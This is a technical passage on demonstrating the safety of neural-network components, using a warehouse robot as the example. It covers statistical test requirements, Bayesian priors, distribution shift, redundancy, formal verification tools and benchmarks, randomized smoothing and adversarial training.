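Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were used in safety functions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for flight control. The mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, one test system would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 systems running in parallel would run for 114 years before the first failure.

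Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut called a reliability growth model. Engineers test a program, remove each fault they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate to the final version. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs and estimated how long it would take to find the last fault before the predicted rate met the requirement. The estimates ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

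The one exception was a program that receives an input only once a month in service. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. The robot's developers could similarly replay 60 million recorded encounters in about ten weeks, at a tenth of a second each, but one robot recording 20 encounters an hour would need the same 3 million hours as before to collect them. Someone would also have to decide the correct output for each recording.

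*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on the same difficulty with software that must be extremely dependable. A Bayesian calculation, which treats the failure rate as uncertain, gives a similar result. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support even odds on another thousand, but not on anything near a million. The same article notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software validation at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

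*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the US fatality rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark for automated cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries and crashes are much more frequent, so a few million failure-free miles could be enough to show that their rates are no higher than for human drivers.

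*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rest on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. The 8.8 billion figure does use a Gaussian approximation, but the approximation is reasonable with 96 expected deaths.

### Adding what engineers knew before the test

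Some evidence about a robot is always available before it is deployed among people. Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine this prior evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which the assessor can rarely justify.

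Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at or below some goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst case needs only two points. After n tests without failure, it puts probability θ on ε itself, the worst value that still meets the goal, and the rest just above p, the unacceptable value that testing is least likely to expose. The confidence that the failure probability is no more than p is then at least

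θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the robot, take p = 0.001 and a goal ε of 0.0001. Solving for n gives the number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

At 50% prior confidence, the method requires more tests than the classical formula, and at 95% it requires none, because the prior belief already assumes the whole claim. For the target of one failure in 10 million hours, with a goal ten times stricter, 90% prior confidence reduces the required testing from 30 million hours to about 8 million, which is still not feasible.

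The argument therefore depends on the evidence for θ. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could bring test mileage down to a feasible level. A researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing that confidence from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and from the record of similar systems. Engineers can use the first source for a car with a separate emergency stop, but not for the warehouse robot, because its network is the safety function. The second source is also limited, because few networks in comparable roles have a long record.

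### Assumptions behind the count

Both the classical and the Bayesian calculations so far rest on three assumptions, and the properties of learned components weaken each of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail for the robot | Properties involved |
|---|---|---|
| Test data follow the operational profile (how often each situation occurs in use) | Test staff wear orange vests, visitors do not | Data dependence, robustness, explainability |
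| Tests are independent | A smeared lens causes a run of misses | Robustness, predictability |
| The model is frozen | The team retrains the network after each incident | Data dependence |

A test can match the profile only in the respects that testers thought to match. If the network responds to vests but no one can explain its behaviour well enough to discover this, testers will not know that the test must include clothing in its true proportions. By contrast, testers of a laser scanner can largely ignore clothing.

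Independence between tests fails most obviously in video, where a hundred frames of one person walking past are much closer to one test than to a hundred. Because the network's behaviour is hard to predict, testers cannot tell how different two scenes must be to count as separate tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence between a classifier's successive decisions as "only approximate, at best".

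Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. Suppose this probability is 0.9 for the robot, while the overall failure probability is still 0.001. Failures then come in bursts of ten on average, so bursts begin a tenth as often as independent failures would occur. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 failure-free demands, instead of 2,995, to reach the same confidence.

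The records can also be misleading, because a log may show that the robot's network made an error without showing whether it missed a person or braked for a shadow. Salako and Muhammad find that claims based on such coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Harmless errors are also hard to count. If the robot brakes and nobody is hurt, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened if it had not braked.

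When only the surroundings change, old evidence may keep part of its value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, model a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with its software unchanged. They assume 80% confidence that the failure probability in each season is below 0.0001, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether winter is a fair guide to summer. The 90% figure is a judgement based on a fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, not a value calculated from those shares. It would be hard to justify the same credit for a car moving from summer to winter.

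### How far a shift can raise the error

Without such a judgement, a general bound shows how much a test result can lose when conditions change. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. Take the set of inputs that the network gets wrong. Its probability in operation can exceed its probability in the test by at most that distance, so

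error in operation ≤ error in the test + total variation distance

If the true error under test conditions is 0.0001 and the distance between the test and operating distributions is 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the error in operation is at most 0.0101, about a hundred times as high. This worst case could arise if one operating image in a hundred showed something absent from the test, such as a person on a scooter, and the network missed every one. Most real shifts do less damage, but the bound is the same for all shifts of the same distance. It also holds when the correct answer for an input changes, provided that the distance is measured over pairs of inputs and correct answers.

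To guarantee an error below 0.001 in this example, the distance must stay below 0.0009. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that for camera images. Engineers can compare features they have recorded, such as the share of images taken at night, but these differences give only a minimum for the full distance, and the guarantee requires a maximum. In the seasonal example, the change in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% means the distance is at least 0.05. The bound would then add at least 0.05 to the winter error, which is fifty times the failure probability of 0.001 that the authors set out to support, so they need the belief that summer is no worse.

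The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends including rare, high-impact events in tests in proportion to their risk rather than their actual frequency. This helps testers find failures, but the raw share of tests that fail no longer estimates the failure rate in service. To estimate that rate, testers must weight the results for each kind of event by how often it occurs in the warehouse.

### Whether a learned component has a failure rate

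Engineers disagree about whether numerical failure targets suit learned components. Under IEC 61508, assessors judge software by how it was developed. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), aviation's software guidelines also rely on the rigour of development and deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), from the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue for the opposite treatment in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They regard machine learning as statistical model fitting and conclude that its errors should take a share of the budget for dangerous random failures. For a SIL 1 function with a permitted failure probability of 0.1 on demand, they give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. The algorithm's share must cover misclassification, at 0.025,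 and the chance that the limits estimated from the training sample are wrong, at twice 0.0125.

Their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement with a normal distribution, and they call it academic because they assume the true model is known. They end by posing two questions about a set of points in a plane, sorted into two classes by an unknown rule. Under what assumptions can anyone make a safety argument for a classifier, and how could anyone check those assumptions? The test-count formula largely answers the first question. If engineers hold back enough independent points from training, they can use those points to bound the error of any kind of classifier. The second question is harder, because engineers would need a way to know that future points will come from the same source.

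The technical report republished by the Bureau of Indian Standards takes a middle position. Its clause on statistical evaluation includes two of Braband and Schäbe's three assessment steps: analysing the model and treating it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. It omits the third, which is giving the model part of the random-failure budget. Under the clause, testing can support a confidence interval on the maximum error for a given distribution of inputs, but not a hard upper bound, and only if the test data sufficiently resemble production data.

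Much of the disagreement is about the source of the randomness. Butler and Finelli attribute it to the inputs, not the program, and Pai accordingly defines the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the model gets wrong. A learned component can therefore have a meaningful failure rate, but that rate depends on both the network and the warehouse. Braband and Schäbe's budget can work while the warehouse stays the same. They go too far in describing the software's own behaviour as random, because hardware faults occur separately in each robot, whereas a hundred robots with the same network will all miss the same visitor in the same pose and light.

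### From a system target to a model error rate

A developer who accepts numerical targets must still translate them into a requirement on the model. Pai does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Loss of the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot is also watching, and the permitted rate is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai then uses a fault tree, which traces how component failures combine to cause a system failure, to derive a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. Because a flight encounters two signs on average, the limit per sign is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴.

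The network does not have to recognise the sign in every image. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time allow time for 12 images, and the system confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. If six detections were enough, for example, and misses were independent from image to image, the network could miss about 12% of images and the system would still meet its target. If instead a dirty or oddly lit sign made the network miss either all 12 images or none, the permitted miss rate would be 0.02%, which is 600 times lower.

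BMW used a different decomposition for an automated driving system that works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call black-box testing of the finished car an "Approval Trap" because it would take a large fleet many years. They instead estimate failure probabilities for individual parts and combine them in a model of the whole system.

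In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. With a small allowance for limited data, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many as the sensor tests used.

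The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for their first analysis because the camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles. If one encounter in 10,000, perhaps in heavy spray, made two sensors fail at once, the true failure probability would be about ten times the estimate, but there would be a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters included no such case.

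### Redundancy and shared failures

How much a second channel helps the warehouse robot depends on the same issue. If two channels each miss one person in a thousand and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each channel's failures are shared, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters, so the second channel reduces misses tenfold instead of a thousandfold. When several channels fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

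Developing two networks separately does not make their failures independent. Suppose 99% of encounters with people are easy and neither network ever fails on them, while each network fails one time in ten on the remaining 1%, such as people crouching in shadow. Each then has an overall failure probability of 0.001. Even if their failures on the hard cases are unrelated, both fail on 1% of those cases, or one encounter in 10,000 overall. If their failures were independent across all encounters, both would fail in only one encounter in a million. The rate is higher because the same cases are hard for both networks.

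Different programmers' mistakes also tend to cause failures on the same inputs. In the experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), as Butler and Finelli report, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and far more of the failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The experimenters rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, and other researchers' experiments confirmed the conclusion.

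That result concerns fairly unreliable programs. Butler and Finelli explain why no experiment could establish independence for very reliable ones. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for a three-version system, when the true figure is about 10⁻⁷.

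Training data is an additional common cause of failure for neural networks. Two networks trained on the same images share the gaps in them, and both can learn the same mistake from wrong labels. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that comparing the outputs of systems trained on the same data is unlikely to reveal scenarios missing from that data. It recommends varying the teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, but gives no measurements of how much each of these reduces shared failures. A developer therefore cannot use a list of these differences to work out the benefit of adding a second network.

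For the robot, pairing the camera network with a laser scanner is more promising than adding a second camera network, because poor light and unusual clothing affect a scanner much less. Both would still miss a person hidden behind a rack. The developers can test the pair directly and count how often both sensors miss the same person. About 30,000 representative encounters without a joint miss would support a joint failure probability below 0.0001 at 95% confidence. Supporting one in a million, the rate expected if the sensors failed independently, would take about 3 million such encounters.

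## Formal proofs about particular networks

A formal proof about a network covers every input in a stated set, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried, whereas a test covers only one input. Such proofs are possible because the parameters stay fixed once training ends. The network is then an ordinary mathematical function, and a precise statement about its outputs is either true or false. A proof holds only for that one network, so the team has to prove the statement again if they retrain it.

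The set is usually a small neighbourhood of a known input. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if it assigns the same class to x and to every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. This means that no single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, changes by more than ε. The class need not be correct. If the network misses a person in the original image, a proof of local robustness shows that it also misses that person in all the neighbouring images.

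Much of the interest in this property comes from adversarial examples, which are tiny, deliberate changes to an input that make a network err. A failed search for such changes does not show that none exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the example of a handwritten "eight" that a network still recognised after a standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a "two".

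### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest proof method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through the layers. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show how it works:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which many networks use. The output class is "person near" when y is positive. At the input (2, 1), z₁ is 3, z₂ is 1 and y is 2, so the output class is "person near". The table shows the limits for two values of ε.

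| Quantity | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| x₂ | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| z₁ | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| z₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| h₁ | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| h₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 to 2.2 |
| y, by intervals | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.2 |
| y, true range | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

For ε = 0.4 the lower limit on y is positive, which proves local robustness. For ε = 0.6 the lower limit is −0.4 and the proof fails, although the true minimum of y is 0.8. The bound becomes loose in the last step. For y to reach −0.4, h₁ would have to be 1.8, which requires x₁ = 1.4, and h₂ would have to be 2.2, which requires x₁ = 2.6. x₁ cannot have both values at once, but the intervals do not record that both hidden units depend on it. In a deep network the bounds can loosen in this way at every layer, until the limits on the output are too wide to prove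 anything.

The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so developers can use it during training. Gowal and colleagues add the worst-case outputs to the training loss, and training then adjusts the network until its simple bounds are tight.

### Exact solving

An exact method either proves the property or finds a counterexample, given enough time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The only non-linear parts of a ReLU network are the max functions, so Reluplex gives each hidden unit two variables, one for the value before the max and one for the value after it. It temporarily allows the second variable to differ from the max of zero and the first. It first satisfies the linear constraints and then corrects the mismatched pairs one by one.

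In the small network with ε = 0.6, the solver looks for a counterexample, a point in the box with y ≤ 0. It might begin with h₁ = h₂ = 0. But z₁ is at least 1.8, so h₁ must equal z₁. For y ≤ 0, h₂ must be at least as large as h₁, so h₂ is also positive and must equal z₂. The condition h₂ ≥ h₁ then becomes x₁ − x₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂, which requires x₂ ≤ 0. In the box, x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1.6, so no counterexample exists.

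If repairs to a unit keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. With n units there could be 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice most splits are unnecessary.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Newer tools combine quickly computed bounds with splitting. They use straight lines to enclose the bent graph of the max function, instead of an interval for h₂. For ε = 0.6, z₂ lies between −0.2 and 2.2, and the line joining the two ends of the graph gives h₂ ≤ 0.917 z₂ + 0.183. Substituting this into y = h₁ − h₂ gives y ≥ 0.083 x₁ + 1.917 x₂ − 0.183. The smallest value of the right-hand side in the box is 0.7, which proves the property without splitting. The bound is better because it combines the two contributions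 of x₁ into one term.

For larger ε the line is also too loose, and the tool splits on the sign of z₂. If z₂ is positive, y = 2x₂. If it is negative, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂. Both expressions are positive in the box as long as ε is below 1. At ε = 1 the box contains x₂ = 0, where y is no longer positive, so splitting proves the property for every ε for which it holds.

| Method | Lower bound on y, for ε from 0.5 to 1 | Proves robustness for ε below |
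|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 − 4ε | 0.5 |
| Straight line | 2.5 − 3ε | 0.83 |
| Splitting | 2 − 2ε | 1 |

This combination is called branch and bound, and the leading tool that uses it is alpha-beta-CROWN. Alpha refers to the slopes of the enclosing lines, which the tool adjusts to tighten the bound. Beta refers to its method for handling splits, which *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes. Each split adds a condition such as z₂ ≥ 0, which the tool includes in the bound as a weighted term. Any non-negative weight leaves the bound valid, so the tool can search for the best weights on a graphics processor without calling a slower general solver. If time runs out, the bounds found so far still hold.

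### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original logic was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the limited memory of certified avionics. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The network scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

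Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and tested each on the networks it applied to.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved on 41, out of time on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved on all |
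| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | Proved on all |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. A particular advisory in one region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property had not allowed for that. The specification was therefore at fault in 35 of 36 cases, and the proof attempts were useful because they exposed this.

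The proved properties are also narrower than their descriptions. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with each aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they cross the 300-foot band in less than a sixth of a second. None of the ten properties states that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. Proving that would require a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues leave that proof to future work.

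### What the tools can now solve

The proof for property 1 on 41 networks took about 110 hours. In the 2026 edition of the annual neural network verification competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, each within a limit of 116 seconds, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks. The previous year's competition had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

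Alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The table gives Alpha-beta-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
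| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |

The largest network in the table has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every problem on VGG-16 and only 62% of those on transformers a thousandth of its size. The type of network and the size of the input region matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The region is very small in some of the VGG-16 problems, which allow only one pixel to change.

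These percentages also do not describe ordinary images, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases. A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof of local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained with recent methods that make proofs easier. They test two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at ε = 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by about 3% of its range. The better network has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and an ordinary accuracy of only 57.2%. Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 32% at the same ε in 2018. Tools now find proofs much faster, but developers have made little progress in training accurate image networks for which such proofs exist.

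### Randomized smoothing

Another approach works for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. Let pA be the probability of that class under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The new classifier then gives the same answer for every change smaller than

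R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all networks that assign class A to a share pA of the original cloud, that share falls most for a network with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. R is the size of the shift at which class A would no longer be that network's most common output. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

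The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so engineers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If 688 copies all give "person near", engineers can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, by the test-count formula from the previous section. With two classes, pB is then at most 0.01, and the radius is 1.16. Even 100,000 copies in full agreement would extend the radius only to about 1.9. Each certificate has up to one chance in a thousand of being wrong, so about ten in 10,000 could be wrong. These statistics are still safer than those of road or warehouse tests because the engineers generate the noise themselves, which makes the samples independent by design and the result independent of any operational profile.

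Smoothing lowers accuracy and makes classification slower. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reach a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1, with an ordinary accuracy of 57%. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the robot would have to run its network on many noisy copies of every frame and still start braking within half a second.

### Distance is a poor description of the warehouse

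The robot's detection claim covers people in dust, fog and unfamiliar clothing, but a small ε around a test image represents none of these conditions. If fog brightens a dark coat from 40 to 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, the change is 80/255, ten times the distance at which certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 35.5%. Smoothing does not cover such a change either, because a radius of 1.16, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, allows each value to change by less than one step on that scale.

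A larger ε would not solve the problem, because the set would then include images in which the person is no longer visible. If every pixel may change by 80 steps, a coat that differs from the wall behind it by less than 160 steps can vanish, and the network should not have to output "person near" for an image of a bare wall. Small pixel changes also do not cover new clothing. If the network responds to orange vests, a small change in brightness leaves the vest orange, so the proof succeeds without revealing that the network relies on the vest.

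The safety case requires a theorem that the network outputs "person near" for every image that shows a person within 5 metres. To state this theorem, engineers would need a formula that decides whether any given grid of pixels shows a person. Nobody has such a formula, and if one existed, the robot could use it instead of the network. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists the absence of a prior specification first among the verification problems for AI.

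### Differences between the proof and the hardware

Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. The result can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex could not guarantee correct results because it used rounded arithmetic itself.

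Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier that allows for its own rounding can still give a wrong result for the network in use. They built networks that detect the order or precision of operations on the machine where they run and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They designed these networks to mislead verifiers, and the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce such behaviour. For the robot, a sensible precaution is to fix the processor and software versions and to require a proof with a margin. In the small network, a proof that y is at least 0.7 leaves far more room for rounding errors than a proof that y is above zero.

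Verification tools can also have faults. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT and one from alpha-beta-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. No other tool found a counterexample, but the organisers had already removed the problems for which they could find one, so the benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs. The competition's long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A safety case would benefit from the same requirement, because an assessor would then have to trust only the checker.

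### Where proofs fit better

The specification problem is much smaller for controllers with a few physical inputs, such as distances, angles and speeds. These inputs have clear meanings, so engineers can write down which combinations are dangerous. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The tools must determine whether a safety condition holds throughout a bounded state space, and whether a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Three tools solved all 12 problems, producing proofs for six and counterexamples for the other six. These results depend on the equations for the system's motion as well as on the network. If the warehouse robot used a small network to choose its speed from its load and the measured distance to a person, engineers could try to prove that it always chooses a speed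 from which the robot can stop in time.

A theorem can also cover some meaningful changes to images. An even haze turns an image x into (1 − t)x + tw, where w is a white image and t is the strength of the haze. If engineers add this formula as a layer in front of the network, the proof has to cover a range of values for only one number, t, instead of millions of pixel values. Real fog is harder because it thickens with distance. One competition benchmark covers small camera movements, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than the vibration of a robot carrying pallets.

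For image changes without a simple formula, researchers can place a generative network, which produces images, in front of the network under test. In one benchmark, the combined network steers a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated limits, so its value depends on how well those images match what the camera will record. With a person detector, for example, if nobody in the generator's training images wore a grey coat, the proof may not cover people who do. The dependence on data has moved from the detector to the generator, and engineers must still examine it by other means.

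Engineers can also prove something about a smaller part that limits the large network's effects, as in a safety cage, without proving anything about the network itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes a supervision function of this kind among its architectural measures. In the warehouse, that part could be a simple check that compares the laser scanner's reading with 5 metres and applies the brakes if needed, whatever the camera network outputs. A proof about this check would cover every possible scanner reading, but not the case where a rack hides a person from the scanner.

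## Experiments on disturbed and unfamiliar inputs

When no theorem is available, engineers can disturb a network's inputs and count the errors. They don't need a formula for what a person looks like, because people have already labelled the original images and the labels usually stay correct after the disturbance. The results cover only the disturbances tested. Researchers may search for the most damaging change within a size limit, imitate common disturbances such as blur and rain, or collect new data from places and times absent from the training data.

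### Searching for the worst small change

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in the 2013 paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimiser to find changes that made the network misclassify them. People could hardly tell the changed images from the originals, and many of the changed images also misled other networks.

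Suppose that, close to one image, the network's score for "person near" is roughly a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights that all have the same size w. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by nεw. Random noise of the same size raises the score through some values and lowers it through others, so its typical total effect is only √n · εw. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. A directed change of one brightness step therefore shifts the score about as much as random noise of 388 steps, which is more than the whole scale from 0 to 255. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how a network can work correctly on a grainy picture and still fail after an invisible change.

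The main defence is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2018. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training makes the average of the worst nearby loss small:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The training algorithm approximates the inner maximum by attacking the network being trained. In projected gradient descent (PGD), it changes the image slightly to raise the loss, trims the total change back to within ε, and repeats. It then adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the attacked image correctly. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

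RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, scores its entries with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained entries with undefended networks. The first two numeric columns below describe the most robust entry on each dataset. The last column is an average over all entries with a known accuracy for an undefended network of exactly the same architecture.

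| Dataset and ε | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

On ImageNet, the attacks turn about one in five correct answers into wrong ones without changing any pixel value by more than 1.6% of its range. The newest entry in the ranking is from 2024.

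These figures also depend on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a 2026 paper, reports results for other RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images. One convolutional network classified 48.4% of images correctly under 100 steps of PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. A smaller transformer scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so which network scored higher depended on the attack. A stronger attack might lower both scores further. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a network's true robustness, while the certified accuracy in the previous section is a lower limit.

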